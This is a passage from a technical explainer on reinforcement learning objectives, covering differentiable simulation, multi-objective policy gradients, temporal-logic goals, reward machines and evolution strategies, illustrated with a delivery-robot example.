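where $D$ is the derivative with respect to the state at step $t$, including its influence through the policy's action. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode. Each step multiplies the result by another derivative of the environment, so small factors compound. If each step multiplies the derivative by 1.1, then 100 steps multiply it by nearly 14,000. *DiffContact* (2026) reports that gradients through long simulations can be unstable, and describes an algorithm called SHAC that differentiates only short stretches and uses a learned value estimate for the rest.

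Contact makes matters worse, because a foot that hits the ground changes speed almost instantly. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) describes how such discontinuities bias the gradient. Some methods mix simulator gradients with score-function ones and give more weight to whichever varies less. This can fail because a gradient that misses a jump may vary very little and still be wrong, as the estimate of 0 for the steering robot was. Before a robot's hand touches a box, moving the hand slightly doesn't move the box, so the derivative is zero and can't guide the hand toward it. According to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026), softening the contact model can supply a nonzero gradient before the two touch.

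These methods have improved quickly. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) keeps the simulated contact stiff and averages gradients over small random variations near each contact. It reports policies that worked on a real humanoid robot without further training, which it describes as probably the first such result for policies trained in a differentiable simulator. But according to *∇Mimic* (2026), the usual choice for humanoids that imitate recorded movements is still PPO, which doesn't differentiate the simulator. Fast parallel simulation now produces samples quickly, which weakens the case for differentiating anything other than the policy.

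Asadulaev and colleagues argue that GRPO is more similar to these methods than it looks. Differentiable operations connect the parts of a language model that process different positions in a text, so the backward pass carries approximate information about how earlier internal states affect later success. The approximation is better when the model is nearly certain of each token. This is a theory of why GRPO works well, and it doesn't mean that GRPO needs the reward's derivative.

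### Combining the objectives

With several objectives, a learner may want to maximise a function $f$ of the expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_M$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(\mathbf{J}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial f}{\partial J_m}\, \nabla_\theta J_m.$$

The policy gradient supplies each $\nabla_\theta J_m$, and the slopes $\partial f / \partial J_m$ act as weights on these gradients. The weights are constants the owner chose in advance if $f$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise they depend on the true expected returns, which the learner has to estimate.

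Putting estimates into a nonlinear function causes bias even when the estimates are right on average. For example, $f = \sqrt{J}$ has slope $1/(2\sqrt{J})$. Suppose the true value of $J$ is 5 and its estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The true slope is 0.224, but the estimated slope is either 0.5 or 0.167, which averages 0.333, almost 50% too high.

With one objective, this would only lengthen the steps, provided the learner estimates the slope and the gradient from separate episodes. With two objectives, it can change the direction of the steps. Suppose $f = \sqrt{J_1} + \sqrt{J_2}$, the true returns are both 5, and only the estimate of $J_1$ is noisy. The noise then makes the learner give $J_1$ about 1.5 times the weight of $J_2$, when the weights should be equal.

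Averaging more episodes reduces the bias. If each episode returns 1 or 9, the average slope falls from 0.333 with one episode to 0.278 with two and 0.245 with four. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) uses such averages for concave functions of the returns, and proves that its algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$.

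*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces this to $1/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That rate is the best possible even for a single reward. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, it means 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. The method uses natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities, and estimates the slopes with multi-level Monte Carlo.

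The technique draws a random level $q$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and runs $2^q$ episodes. It then computes

$$\text{slope from 1 episode} + 2^q\,(\text{slope from all } 2^q \text{ episodes} - \text{slope from the first half}).$$

If $2^q$ exceeds a preset cap, the method runs one episode and leaves out the correction. Level $q$ is drawn with probability $1/2^q$, which cancels the factor $2^q$, so each correction counts once on average and the sum telescopes. With a cap of 4, the example gives $0.333 - 0.055 - 0.034$, or about 0.245, which is the average slope from four episodes, but the method runs only 2.25 episodes on average. With a cap of 1,024, it has the bias of a batch of 1,024 but runs about 10 episodes on average. Individual estimates are noisier because the rare large corrections have large multipliers.

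Some bias therefore remains, but Ganesh and Aggarwal keep it small enough by setting the cap at $1/\epsilon^2$. They prove that the technique is unnecessary if the second derivatives of $f$ also change smoothly. The bias from a plain average of $B$ episodes then shrinks in proportion to $1/B$ instead of $1/\sqrt{B}$, and ordinary natural policy gradient achieves the same $1/\epsilon^2$ sample complexity. The square root meets this condition as long as the returns stay above some positive number. The new estimator matters more for a function such as $-\max(0, c - J)^2$, which penalises falling short of a target $c$ and whose second derivative jumps at the target.

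Both guarantees assume a flexible policy class, and add an error term when the class can't represent good policies. They also assume that the gradient of $f$ is continuous. This rules out scoring a policy by the worse of two objectives, because the gradient can jump where the objectives are equal.

Checked answers provide another case of a nonlinear $f$. Each question has its own probability of a correct answer, so one can treat the questions as separate objectives. Davis and Recht show that common algorithms maximise the average of some increasing function $h$ of these probabilities. Plain REINFORCE uses the probability itself. GRPO uses roughly the arcsine of its square root, and fine-tuning on correct answers alone uses roughly the logarithm. For the one-parameter policy that picks a door, the gradients with very large groups would be:

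| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Training on correct answers alone therefore puts much more emphasis on hard questions. Smaller groups weaken this effect, because about 92% of groups contain no correct answer when each has eight answers and the success probability is 0.01. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to the success probability itself. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise all of them.

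### A hard threshold

Suppose the owner is satisfied if average safety is at least 5 and dissatisfied otherwise. Satisfaction is then a step function of average safety that jumps from 0 to 1 at 5. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 5, where it is undefined. A robot that chooses its three routes with equal probability has an average safety of 4.67, just below the threshold. By the chain rule, the gradient of satisfaction is the slope of the step times the gradient of average safety. This product is zero even though the safety gradient isn't, so the robot doesn't learn.

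The result is different if the threshold applies to each delivery. Only the park has a safety of at least 5, so one delivery in three passes. The gradient of the chance of passing is $(-0.11, -0.11, 0.22)$ for road, alley and park, so following it makes the robot choose the park more often. Averaging over the robot's random choices smooths the step here because the step is part of the reward, but it can't smooth a step that is applied after the averaging.

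A designer who wants a limit on the average therefore has to get a gradient from somewhere else. A Lagrange multiplier provides one by penalizing shortfall at a constant rate, while Tercan and Prabhu's projection algorithm never differentiates its thresholds.

### Multiple-gradient descent

It is also possible to combine gradients without choosing any $f$. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, looks for a step that improves every objective at once. For maximisation, with gradients $\mathbf{g}_1, \dots, \mathbf{g}_M$, the algorithm finds their shortest convex combination:

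$$\mathbf{d} = \sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{g}_i, \quad \text{where } \lambda \text{ minimises } \left\|\sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{g}_i\right\|^2 \text{ subject to } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

For two gradients, Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the weight on the first in closed form:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{(\mathbf{g}_2 - \mathbf{g}_1)\cdot \mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_1 - \mathbf{g}_2\|^2}$$

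If the weight on $\mathbf{g}_1$ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the method uses the nearest endpoint. For example, the gradients $\mathbf{g}_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{g}_2 = (-0.5, 1)$ have opposite signs in the first parameter. The weight on $\mathbf{g}_1$ is $1.75/3.25$, or about 0.54, and the step is about $(0.31, 0.46)$. Each objective's rate of improvement is the dot product of its gradient with the step, which is about 0.31 for both.

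If $\mathbf{d}$ is the shortest convex combination of the gradients, no gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ can have a dot product with $\mathbf{d}$ smaller than $\|\mathbf{d}\|^2$, because moving from $\mathbf{d}$ slightly towards $\mathbf{g}_i$ would then give a shorter combination. Every objective therefore improves along $\mathbf{d}$ at a rate of at least $\|\mathbf{d}\|^2$.

A plain sum of the gradients doesn't guarantee that both objectives improve. If the second gradient were ten times as long, at $(-5, 10)$, the sum would be $(-4, 10)$, and following it would make the first objective worse. The shortest combination would be about $(0.74, 0.44)$, which still improves both.

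For the robot that starts with equal probabilities, the shortest combination is the average of the speed and safety gradients. As the robot follows it, it takes the alley less and less often and approaches an even mixture of road and park, which is on the Pareto front.

The owner cannot choose where on the Pareto front the robot ends up. Lin and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on a synthetic problem, and it found solutions only in the middle of the front. Their own method divides the space of outcomes into sectors and restricts each run to one sector.

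### Where multiple-gradient descent stops

The algorithm stops when the shortest weighted combination of the gradients is zero, because no small step then improves every objective to first order. Such a point is called Pareto-stationary, and Désidéri proved that the algorithm converges to one.

Every Pareto-optimal setting of unconstrained parameters is Pareto-stationary, because otherwise a small step would improve every objective. The reverse doesn't hold, because if one objective's gradient is zero, putting all the weight on that objective makes the weighted sum of gradients zero, whatever the other gradients are. The algorithm can therefore stop at a point where only one objective is at a local maximum, or even at its minimum. If every expected return were concave in the parameters, a Pareto-stationary point would be at least weakly Pareto-optimal, but expected returns generally aren't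 concave.

In practice a learner stops when the combination is short enough, which can also happen too early. Suppose the robot takes the alley on 98% of trips and each of the other routes on 1%. Its value vector is $(4.02, 4.02)$, well short of $(5, 5)$. The softmax changes very slowly when one probability is near 1, so the squared length of the shortest combination is only about 0.0006. A learner with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop there.

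Noise causes a bias similar to the one with $\sqrt{J}$. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, show that the shortest combination is biased even if every gradient estimate is unbiased, because the weights depend on the estimates. Suppose there is one parameter and the two gradients are 1 and 0, so the shortest combination is 0. If the estimate of the second gradient is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the shortest combination is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Larger batches reduce the bias.

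Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine multiple-gradient descent with Chebyshev scalarisation so that the owner can influence where the search ends. In their actor-critic algorithm, MOCHA, a critic estimates the value of states on each objective, and an actor uses these estimates to improve the policy. MOCHA chooses the weights on the gradients by trading off a short combined gradient against more weight on the objectives with the largest shortfalls. The owner's weights scale both the shortfalls and the gradients. MOCHA changes the gradient weights gradually to limit the bias from noise.

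Hairi and colleagues prove that MOCHA reaches an $\epsilon$-Pareto-stationary policy with about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to a logarithmic factor and an error that depends on how well the critic can represent the values. Ganesh and Aggarwal prove a similar rate, but their $\epsilon$ is the loss in utility compared with the best policy, while MOCHA's bounds the squared length of the combined gradient. Halving that length therefore takes about 16 times as many samples, and even then the policy could be as poor as that of the robot that nearly always takes the alley. Hairi and colleagues settle for stationarity because finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard in general.

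They tested MOCHA on logs from the video app Kuaishou, with clicks, likes, comments, dislikes and watch time as objectives. Compared with a policy that imitates the logged recommendations, it raised clicks by 4.0%, likes by 8.0% and watch time by 7.0%, the best result among five methods for each. It came third on dislikes and fourth on comments, which fell by 4.1%. The theorem requires every weight to be positive, but the owner's weight on dislikes was zero, so the experiment doesn't directly test the guarantee.

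### Policies without a derivative

All of these methods except the pathwise ones need action probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) covers only distributions with this property, and Hairi and colleagues call the property necessary for policy gradients. Neural networks with a softmax output have it, but decision trees and ordinary computer programs usually don't.

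Suppose the robot follows a one-line decision tree that takes the road if the parcel weighs more than $t$ kilograms and the park otherwise. For any given parcel, one route has probability 1 and the other 0. Changing $t$ slightly doesn't change these probabilities unless the parcel weighs almost exactly $t$, so the policy-gradient formula gives zero for both objectives. But if parcels are equally likely to weigh anything from 0 to 10 kilograms, average speed is $10 - t$ and average safety is $t$, so the correct derivatives are $-1$ and $1$.

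One solution is to soften the tree, so that the probability of taking the road rises gradually as the weight passes $t$. This restores the derivative but makes the policy random near the threshold. Turning the policy back into a hard rule after training may change its returns. Another solution is to draw $t$ at random and adjust the distribution it comes from, as evolution strategies do with a network's parameters.

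The structure of a tree or program is harder to adjust, because adding a test or swapping two instructions isn't a small change in any parameter. A policy gradient can still train a language model that writes programs, since the probability of each program is differentiable in the model's parameters. Without such a model, a search has to propose modified programs, run them and keep the ones that score well.

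## Goals written in temporal logic or as automata

An owner may want the delivery robot to eventually reach its charger and never enter a red zone. This goal is a yes-or-no condition on the robot's whole run, not on a single state or action. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for writing such conditions exactly. Computer scientists first used it to verify that systems behave as intended.

An LTL formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, here "charger" and "red". The designer supplies a labelling function, which lists the propositions that hold in each state. The formula joins them with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\lnot$) and four operators for time: $\mathsf{X}$ (at the next step), $\mathsf{F}$ (eventually), $\mathsf{G}$ (always) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until). The robot's goal is

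$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{charger} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\lnot\text{red}.$$

A slightly different formula, $\lnot\text{red}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{charger}$, forbids the red zone only until the robot reaches the charger. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write standard control problems the same way. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is $\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$. Each run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

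### Joining the automaton to the environment

A finite automaton can track the robot's progress. It needs three states, and the table gives the next state for each thing that can happen:

| Current state | At the charger | In the red zone | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Charged | Failed | Searching |
| Charged | Charged | Failed | Charged |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches Charged and stays there forever.

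The robot's position alone doesn't show whether it has already been through the red zone. The product construction therefore pairs the position $s$ with the automaton's state $u$, and each pair $(s, u)$ is one state of a larger MDP. At every step, the environment determines the next position, and that position's label determines the next automaton state.

The history-dependent goal can now be written as an ordinary reward on the larger state: the robot receives 1 for moving from Searching to Charged, and −1 for moving from Charged to Failed. Without discounting, the total is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected return equals the probability of success.

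The added memory can be essential. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the score is the long-run average reward per step, a car that makes one visit and then stays at home forever scores the same as a car that never leaves home, whatever the transition rewards are. An automaton that records whether the car has made no visits, one or several solves this, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step on which the count is one.

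Other goals never finish, such as returning to the charger again and again ($\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{charger}$). A Büchi automaton handles these by accepting runs that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Büchi automata recognise exactly the ω-regular conditions, which include everything LTL can express.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) attaches rewards directly to the automaton. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward function for each state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that people write reward functions as programs, so there is little reason to hide the program from the learner.

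In the running example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot gets the coffee. Reaching the office from the second state earns a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

Ordinary Q-learning works on the product of the building and the machine, but it learns only from what happened. After the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, a method called CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) works out the reward and next machine state that the same move would have produced from each machine state, and learns from all of them. A robot that enters the office without coffee would normally learn only that going there doesn't help it find coffee. With CRM it also learns how to reach the office once it has coffee. The counterfactual experiences are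 accurate because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves through the building, and CRM with a table of values still converges to an optimal policy.

A second method, HRM, trains a separate sub-policy for each move between machine states, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. HRM often learns faster at first, but each sub-policy finishes its own stage as quickly as possible. The robot goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter.

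Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM and HRM on a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. Over 20 runs, CRM completed 9 laps on average and HRM about 6. HRM ran at full speed to each end and overshot, while CRM learned to slow down before turning. The underlying algorithm, DDPG, did no better than random on the plain product, even after 30 million steps.

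HRM did better than CRM when the robot had to reach a distant point and earned the main reward only on arrival. With HRM, the robot arrived in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Both methods need more computation per step. With a table of values, CRM makes one update for every machine state at each step, while ordinary Q-learning makes a single update.

CRM requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. The basic policy gradient is not off-policy, so it can use the product state but not CRM's invented experiences.

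### When success is too rare

The product of the environment and the automaton supplies memory, and a policy gradient can then use the reward because it never differentiates the reward function. But neither the product nor the policy gradient makes success more common. Suppose the way to the charger passes 20 junctions with two exits each, and every wrong turn leads into the red zone. A robot that turns at random succeeds in about one episode in a million and earns 0 in the rest.

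CRM doesn't help here because the automaton has no stage between Searching and Charged in which a wrong turn would have earned a reward. HRM did well on the distant-point task because its machine divided the route into five legs and gave the robot a bonus for completing each. A designer has to put intermediate stages into the machine to get this benefit. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried computing extra rewards automatically from the machine's structure, which usually helped CRM and Q-learning on grids but not on continuous tasks.

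### Discounting changes the goal

The reward of 1 and −1 matches the probability of success only without discounting, but most algorithms discount. Suppose the robot can reach the charger by a safe route of 20 steps or a shortcut of 5 steps with a 10% chance of entering the red zone, and the episode ends at the charger. The expected discounted rewards are:

| Discount factor | Safe route | Shortcut |
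|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The safe route always has the higher probability of success, but the robot prefers it only if the discount factor is above about 0.993. If the shortcut's risk were 1%, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.9993. As with the large weights used to approximate a strict priority, nobody can tell what value is high enough without knowing the options.

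Discounting can also favour risk in a task that never ends. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that patrols four rooms and earns a reward for each round. A dangling wire blocks the shortest circuit. The robot can take a longer path forever, or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of being disabled. The discounted reward favours fixing the wire, because the benefit of shorter rounds outweighs the risk.

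Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that discounted reward machines cannot in general guarantee that the optimal policy is the one most likely to succeed, even when the goal is simply to eventually reach a place. They construct a set of states and actions for which every discounted reward machine fails to do this under some transition probabilities. In their proof, the best policy succeeds with certainty, but so slowly that discounting removes most of its reward.

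*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves that, under one further assumption, some reward bound and discount factor make the two optimal policies coincide for every LTL formula and environment. The results are compatible because the right discount factor depends on the transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) notes the same pattern in reward schemes going back to 2014, which match the LTL goal only in a limit that their settings never reach.

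*DeepLTL* (2024) uses a fix called eventual discounting, which discounts only when the automaton visits an accepting state. Time spent searching then doesn't reduce the return, so the robot chooses the safe route at any discount factor. The return still doesn't match the goal exactly, because a robot that charges and later enters the red zone keeps the reward it collected before entering.

Another fix is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching or avoiding a place, and it also works for the charger goal if the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step in Charged. It is harder for goals such as returning to the charger again and again. For example, one policy might return every 1,000 steps without fail, while another returns every 10 steps but has a 10% chance of breaking down at the start. The first is certain to satisfy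 the formula, but with a reward of 1 per visit it averages only 0.001 per step, compared with 0.09 for the second.

Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only the labels can solve this problem in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves it for every ω-regular goal by letting the machine also depend on the environment's states and actions. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent keeps to one fixed way of satisfying the goal forever, so the frequency of visits no longer matters.

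In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) report that learning from average rewards was more effective than discounting-based methods on tasks that never restart. Their guarantee covers goals that a run can still satisfy whatever has happened so far, such as returning to the charger again and again, but not goals such as "never enter the red zone".

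### No guarantee from a finite sample

For an ordinary discounted reward, some algorithms are guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With probability at least $1-\delta$, they learn a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, after a number of steps that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the problem. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal has such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it.

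The charger goal fails this test because a robot that hasn't charged yet might still do so, and one that has charged might still enter the red zone.

To see why this matters, suppose the robot is in a lobby with two levers. Each pull of one lever has a probability $p$ of opening the door to the charger. Each pull of the other has the same probability of dropping the robot into the red zone. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that always pulls the right lever succeeds with probability 1, and one that always pulls the wrong lever with probability 0. Until something opens, the robot can only guess which is which. Yang and colleagues show that the number of pulls it needs is at least

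$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 160 pulls if $p = 0.01$ and 1,600 if $p = 0.001$. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no number of pulls is enough for every environment. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on a problem like this one, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

Discounting avoids the difficulty by making the choice of lever matter less. If $p$ is one in a million and the discount factor is 0.99, even the right lever is worth only about 0.0001, so a wrong guess barely lowers the return. Under the LTL goal, the same mistake loses all the achievable value.

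A designer can recover the guarantee by adding a deadline, for example asking the robot to reach the charger within 100 steps and avoid the red zone until then. Knowing the smallest transition probability in the environment also helps, because it limits how long a rare event can stay hidden. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that an algorithm with neither can still converge to an optimal policy in the limit. But the owner has no general way to know how close the robot's policy is to optimal at any given time.

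### Signal temporal logic

LTL treats a robot that stops a metre short of its charger the same as one that never leaves the depot. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies similar operators to measured quantities such as distance, and scores how well a run satisfies the formula. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the scoring rules. A condition such as "distance above 1" scores the distance minus 1. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the scores they combine, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. The run satisfies the formula if the final score is positive and violates it if the score is negative.

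Suppose the formula is "distance always above 1" and the robot measures distances of 3, 1.5 and 0.8. The margins are 2, 0.5 and −0.2, and the score is the smallest margin, −0.2. A robot that stayed at 0.8 throughout would get the same score, and raising the second distance from 1.5 to 2.5 would not change it. If a formula combines metres with battery charge, the score also depends on the units.

The minimum has a kink wherever two moments tie for worst, and elsewhere its slope is zero for every moment but one. The same smoothing as in the smoothed Chebyshev score gives a substitute for margins $m_1, \dots, m_n$:

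$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k m_i}.$$

With $k = 1$, the example scores −0.67, and the three moments receive 7%, 31% and 62% of the slope. A method that differentiates the score can then improve all three moments at once. But the substitute can be up to $\log(n)/k$ below the true minimum, so a robot that keeps a distance of 1.5 at all three moments satisfies the formula but scores −0.60. Raising $k$ to 10 brings the original example within 0.0001 of the true score, but the worst moment again receives 99.9% of the slope.

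A policy gradient can use either version. Both score a whole episode rather than summing step rewards, so the learner either receives the score at the end or keeps a running summary in its state.

A high average score also doesn't mean a high chance of success. A policy whose margin is always 0.1 never fails, while one whose margin is 3 on half its runs and −1 on the other half has a higher average score, 1, but fails half the time.

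### Ranking logical goals

Both parts of the charger formula are equally necessary, but an owner who cares more about the red zone can rank them instead. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, applies a lexicographic order to the probabilities of satisfying several ω-regular objectives.

Suppose that leaving the depot carries a 1% risk of entering the red zone, and the robot otherwise always reaches the charger. The combined formula favours leaving, which succeeds 99% of the time. If avoiding the red zone comes first, the robot never leaves. In *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues name weighted preference as another main approach. If the weights on the two probabilities add up to 1, the robot leaves unless the weight on avoiding the red zone is above 0.99.

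*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* ranks a logical goal above an ordinary discounted reward. For the patrolling robot, the logical goal is to keep completing rounds forever. With this objective, Q-learning found the path that avoids the wire.

### What each formalism can express

Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by the rankings of policies they can produce and find that reward machines, LTL and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two can't.

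No LTL formula can strictly rank the robot's three routes. Each route leads to a fixed outcome that either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so at least two routes must tie. A simple reward for speed ranks the road above the alley and the alley above the park. Discounted reward machines have the opposite weakness, because they can't value fast and slow arrivals at the charger equally. The translation from ω-regular goals to average rewards doesn't contradict this comparison, because it preserves only the best policy, not the ranking of the others.

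Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both widely expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. A designer therefore has to choose one to suit the task. A reward is probably better if partial success has value, and a formula is probably better if only completion matters.

### Learned and combined machines

Writing a new machine and training a new policy for every task is laborious. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) train one skill for each proposition and combine the skills for each new formula. To satisfy "A or B", the agent takes the larger of the two skills' value estimates, and for "A and B" it takes the smaller. The agent can attempt tasks such as visiting a button and then a cylinder without entering a blue region, with no further training. They assume that actions have predictable results, which ensures that the policy with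 the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas as the events that move a reward machine from state to state. They tested this on a grid where an agent must pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12×12 grid, their method had a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for PPO without the machine. On a 7×7 grid, both scored 0.97. They ran only five training runs for each method and grid size. The gain probably comes more from the machine than from STL's graded scores, because the formulas only check simple facts such as whether the agent has the key.

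Gómez Ruiz and colleagues make more use of temporal logic in their cart-pole experiment. The cart has to reach region A and then region B while keeping the pole upright, but some policies stopped at A to collect the small reward there. The researchers wrote a formula that is true when the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, and ended the episode when this happened. The policies then learned to reach B in all ten training runs.

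All these methods need someone to supply the labelling function. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn both the labels and the automaton from raw observations and rewards. One network assigns each observation a probability for every symbol, and the automaton's transitions are also probabilities, so the whole model is differentiable. Training adjusts it to predict the rewards the agent has received. A temperature setting can push the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes the model behave more like an ordinary automaton.

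On navigation tasks with either coordinates or images as input, agents that used the learned automaton generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, which keep a memory of past observations but have no explicit automaton. The advantage was largest on tasks with items to avoid, where mistakes bring an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference. However, Dewidar and Umili gave the model the true number of symbols, which a designer usually wouldn't know for a new task.

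## Evolution strategies for objectives without usable derivatives

Dewidar and Umili obtained a derivative by softening the automaton. An evolution strategy leaves the goal unchanged and needs none of the four derivatives that other methods may use. It makes randomly perturbed copies of a policy's parameters, scores each copy and moves the parameters towards the copies that scored well. The score can come from an automaton, a set of unit tests or a stopwatch, because the algorithm needs only a number.

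*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) traces evolution strategies to 1965. The original version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. Modern versions use the scores of all the copies.

### The algorithm and its estimator

Let $F(\theta)$ be the score of a policy with parameters $\theta$. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to robots and video games, each round has three steps:

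1. Draw $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ with one entry per parameter, each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Run a copy of the policy with parameters $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ for each $i$, and record its score $F_i$. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations.
3. Update the parameters, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

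On average, this step follows the gradient of a smoothed objective, the mean score of the perturbed copies:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

To see why, write $x = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$ for a copy's parameters. They follow a normal distribution centred on $\theta$, with density $p_\theta(x)$, so $J_\sigma$ is the integral of $F(x)\,p_\theta(x)$. Only the density depends on $\theta$. The gradient of its logarithm is $(x - \theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then gives

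$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right].$$

Evolution strategies use the policy-gradient argument with random parameters in place of random actions, so only the normal density of the parameters, which the designer supplies, has to be differentiable.

Suppose there is one parameter, and $F$ pays 1 if $\theta$ is above 0 and nothing otherwise. At $\theta = -1$ the slope of $F$ is zero. The slope of the smoothed objective depends on $\sigma$:

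| $\sigma$ | Copies that score 1 | Smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 46.0% | 0.04 |

With $\sigma = 1$, about one copy in six lands above 0, and those copies pull $\theta$ upwards. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a copy would have to land ten standard deviations from $\theta$ to get above 0, so in practice every copy scores 0 and $\theta$ doesn't move. An evolution strategy can therefore work without a derivative only if some copies score differently from others.

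The same calculation works for the robot whose one-line decision tree compares the parcel's weight with a threshold $t$. Perturbing $t$ gives the correct slope of average speed, $-1$, where the policy gradient gave zero. The estimate is noisy, though. With $t = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and one delivery per copy, a single copy's estimate has a standard deviation of about 7, so averaging over 1,000 copies still leaves an error of about 0.2.

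An evolution strategy can also handle a threshold on an average, where the chain rule gave a gradient of zero. The robot that chooses its routes with equal probability has an average safety of 4.67, and its owner wants at least 5. If $\sigma = 0.1$, about 8% of perturbed copies have an average safety above 5, so their scores differ from those of the rest. However, safety varies so much between deliveries that measuring one copy's average to within 0.1 takes about 1,700 deliveries. A Lagrange multiplier needs far fewer in this case.

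### What smoothing does to the goal

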